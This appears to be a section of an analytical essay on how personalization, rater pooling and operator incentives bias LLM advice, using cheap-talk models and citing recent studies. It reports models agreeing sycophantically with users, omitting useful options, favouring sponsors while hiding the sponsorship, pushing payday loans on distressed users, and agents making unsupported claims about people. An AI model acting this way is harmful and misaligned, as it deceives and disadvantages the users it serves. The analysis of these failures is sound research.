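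Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, reversed the preference stated in a user's profile and kept the question the same. The answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases, though the figure would be lower in ordinary use because they had written the questions to touch on the stated preference. They also took 1,000 sycophantic answers and repeated the queries under 20 other personalisation conditions. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and specific to one profile in only 5.5%. These results suggest that models share a tendency to lean toward the user, and that the profile determines which way they lean.

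Profiles also affect what an assistant leaves out. Wang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests for advice to 13 models on behalf of 50 invented people, and listed the options that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without a profile and 34.2% with one. Across models, the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and health. A regression on part of the data found a much smaller effect of profiles, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A user who hears only the options chosen for people like her cannot notice the others, whereas a public answer would have listed them for everyone.

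An assistant without memory still tailors its answers to some extent, because the question itself contains clues about the user. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 14 models without a user profile agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users whose message signalled that they didn't want disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

Present assistants are therefore partly public and partly private, and Goltsman and Pavlov found that a mixture can be better than either. Suppose the adviser's gap is 0 with Ana and 0.25 with Ben. The adviser first announces publicly whether θ is above or below 0.27. If it is below, the adviser privately tells Ana the exact figure. If it is above, the adviser tells neither anything more. Ana's and Ben's combined loss is 0.0670, compared with 0.0729 when all advice is public and 0.0833 when it is all private. The adviser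 has to withhold the exact figure from Ana when θ is high, even though their interests coincide. It would like to announce "above" more often to push Ben upward, but is deterred because Ana would then lose her precise advice. A developer could imitate the public part with a general guide that every user sees, but the private part would be hard to enforce.

### Ratings from people who disagree

The adviser's aims are also a compromise among the people who rated it. Suppose 60% of raters like the figure θ best and 40% like θ + 0.1. If they marked each figure down by its squared distance from their favourite, θ + 0.04 would get the best average score, and an adviser trained on these scores would have b = 0.04.

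Developers usually collect choices between pairs of answers instead. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that when raters differ for reasons the data don't record, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives, averaged over voters. If the alternatives lie evenly along the scale and θ is not too close to either end, a rater whose favourite figure is x prefers a to a random alternative with probability 1 − 2|a − x|. The median favourite, θ, then has the highest average. With the proportions reversed, the squared scores would give θ + 0.06 and the pairwise choices θ + 0.1. The same raters can therefore produce different biases depending on whether the developer asks them for scores or pairwise choices.

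Pairwise choices record which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to her. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, low-income students are a minority of users who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and the reward model gives their interest too little weight. The savings adviser may fail a minority of its users in a similar way. If two in five users want θ + 0.1 because they have unrecorded pensions, an adviser that aims at θ has a gap of −0.1 with each of them, and more ratings of the same kind would not reduce it.

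Later work on real ratings shows how pooling can conceal such differences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared claims with low and high stakes for the user. From low to high stakes, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A developer who gave the two collections equal weight would find a margin of about 10 points at both levels and might conclude that stakes make no difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and rebalancing the data by type of claim before training. This would help with labelled differences, but would not separate raters by circumstances that were never recorded.

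### Developer, operator and user

The advice reflects the interests of some people who never hear it. The developer trains the model, an operator such as a travel site deploys it with its own system prompt, and the user asks the questions. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) represent an agent with several principals as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy.

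With squared losses, an adviser that minimizes the weighted sum of its principals' losses has a single bias, b. Suppose the user has a weight of 0.7 and does best by investing θ. The operator has a weight of 0.2 and wants her to invest 0.25 more than that. The developer, which fears complaints, has a weight of 0.1 and wants her to invest 0.1 less than θ. The adviser aims at θ + 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.1, so b = 0.04. If the system prompt raises the operator's weight to 0.4 at the user's expense, b becomes 0.09. A measured b would therefore depend on the weights given to the principals as much as on the model.

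Those weights are not stable in current models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 of them and found that even leading ones often failed to keep consistent priorities when users' instructions conflicted. They trace this partly to training, which normally presents all instructions as coming from one user and reduces preferences to one reward.

Advertising provides the clearest evidence on operators. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models act as booking assistants for a site with sponsorship deals. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsors but did not require it. When choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Many models also concealed the sponsorship. When GPT-5.1 suggested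 a sponsored airline to a user who had asked to book a different one, it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, so the user could not have taken it into account.

The operator's influence also varied with the user. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 74% and 27%. This may reflect some concern for users, since a few hundred dollars matter less to a rich traveller, but it means the gap varies from user to user even when the operator and model stay the same.

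A user can sometimes counter the operator's influence. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with twelve models and had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. A strategic sender that wanted the sale would have tried to steer the user another way, for example by slanting the table. The drop suggests that the models were following a weak instruction from the operator until the user gave a clearer one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) is consistent with this. Models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, while models without that instruction described both kinds alike.

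The developer may have to protect the user in such cases. Maier and colleagues also had the assistant promote payday lenders to users in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, as measured by a simple keyword count. Comparison tables do little for someone who should not be buying the product at all, and Maier and colleagues conclude that only safety training can help in that case.

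### One shared agent or one for each user

Giving each user a separate agent does not remove the conflict between users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with teams of agents serving one user each, in four simulated settings where users compete for something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The single agent generally did better. In the computing budget setting, with Claude Opus 5 as the model, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could exchange messages. In group orders and bookings, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

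This is only indirect evidence about advice, because Paliskara and colleagues measured how well agents coordinate, not how much a user can learn from what an agent tells her. Many of the failures also had little to do with conflicting aims. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but had it in its context only about half to two-thirds of the time. When agents were made to read their messages before ordering, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated unchanged. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

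The closest link to cheap talk is that in more than half of the group-order runs with Claude models, one of the separate agents made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these claims caused the poor results. To find out whether a shared adviser is more credible than separate ones, researchers would have to give advisers objectives that differ from two users' objectives in opposite directions, vary whether the advisers can tell the users apart, and measure how accurately each user can infer θ from the answers.
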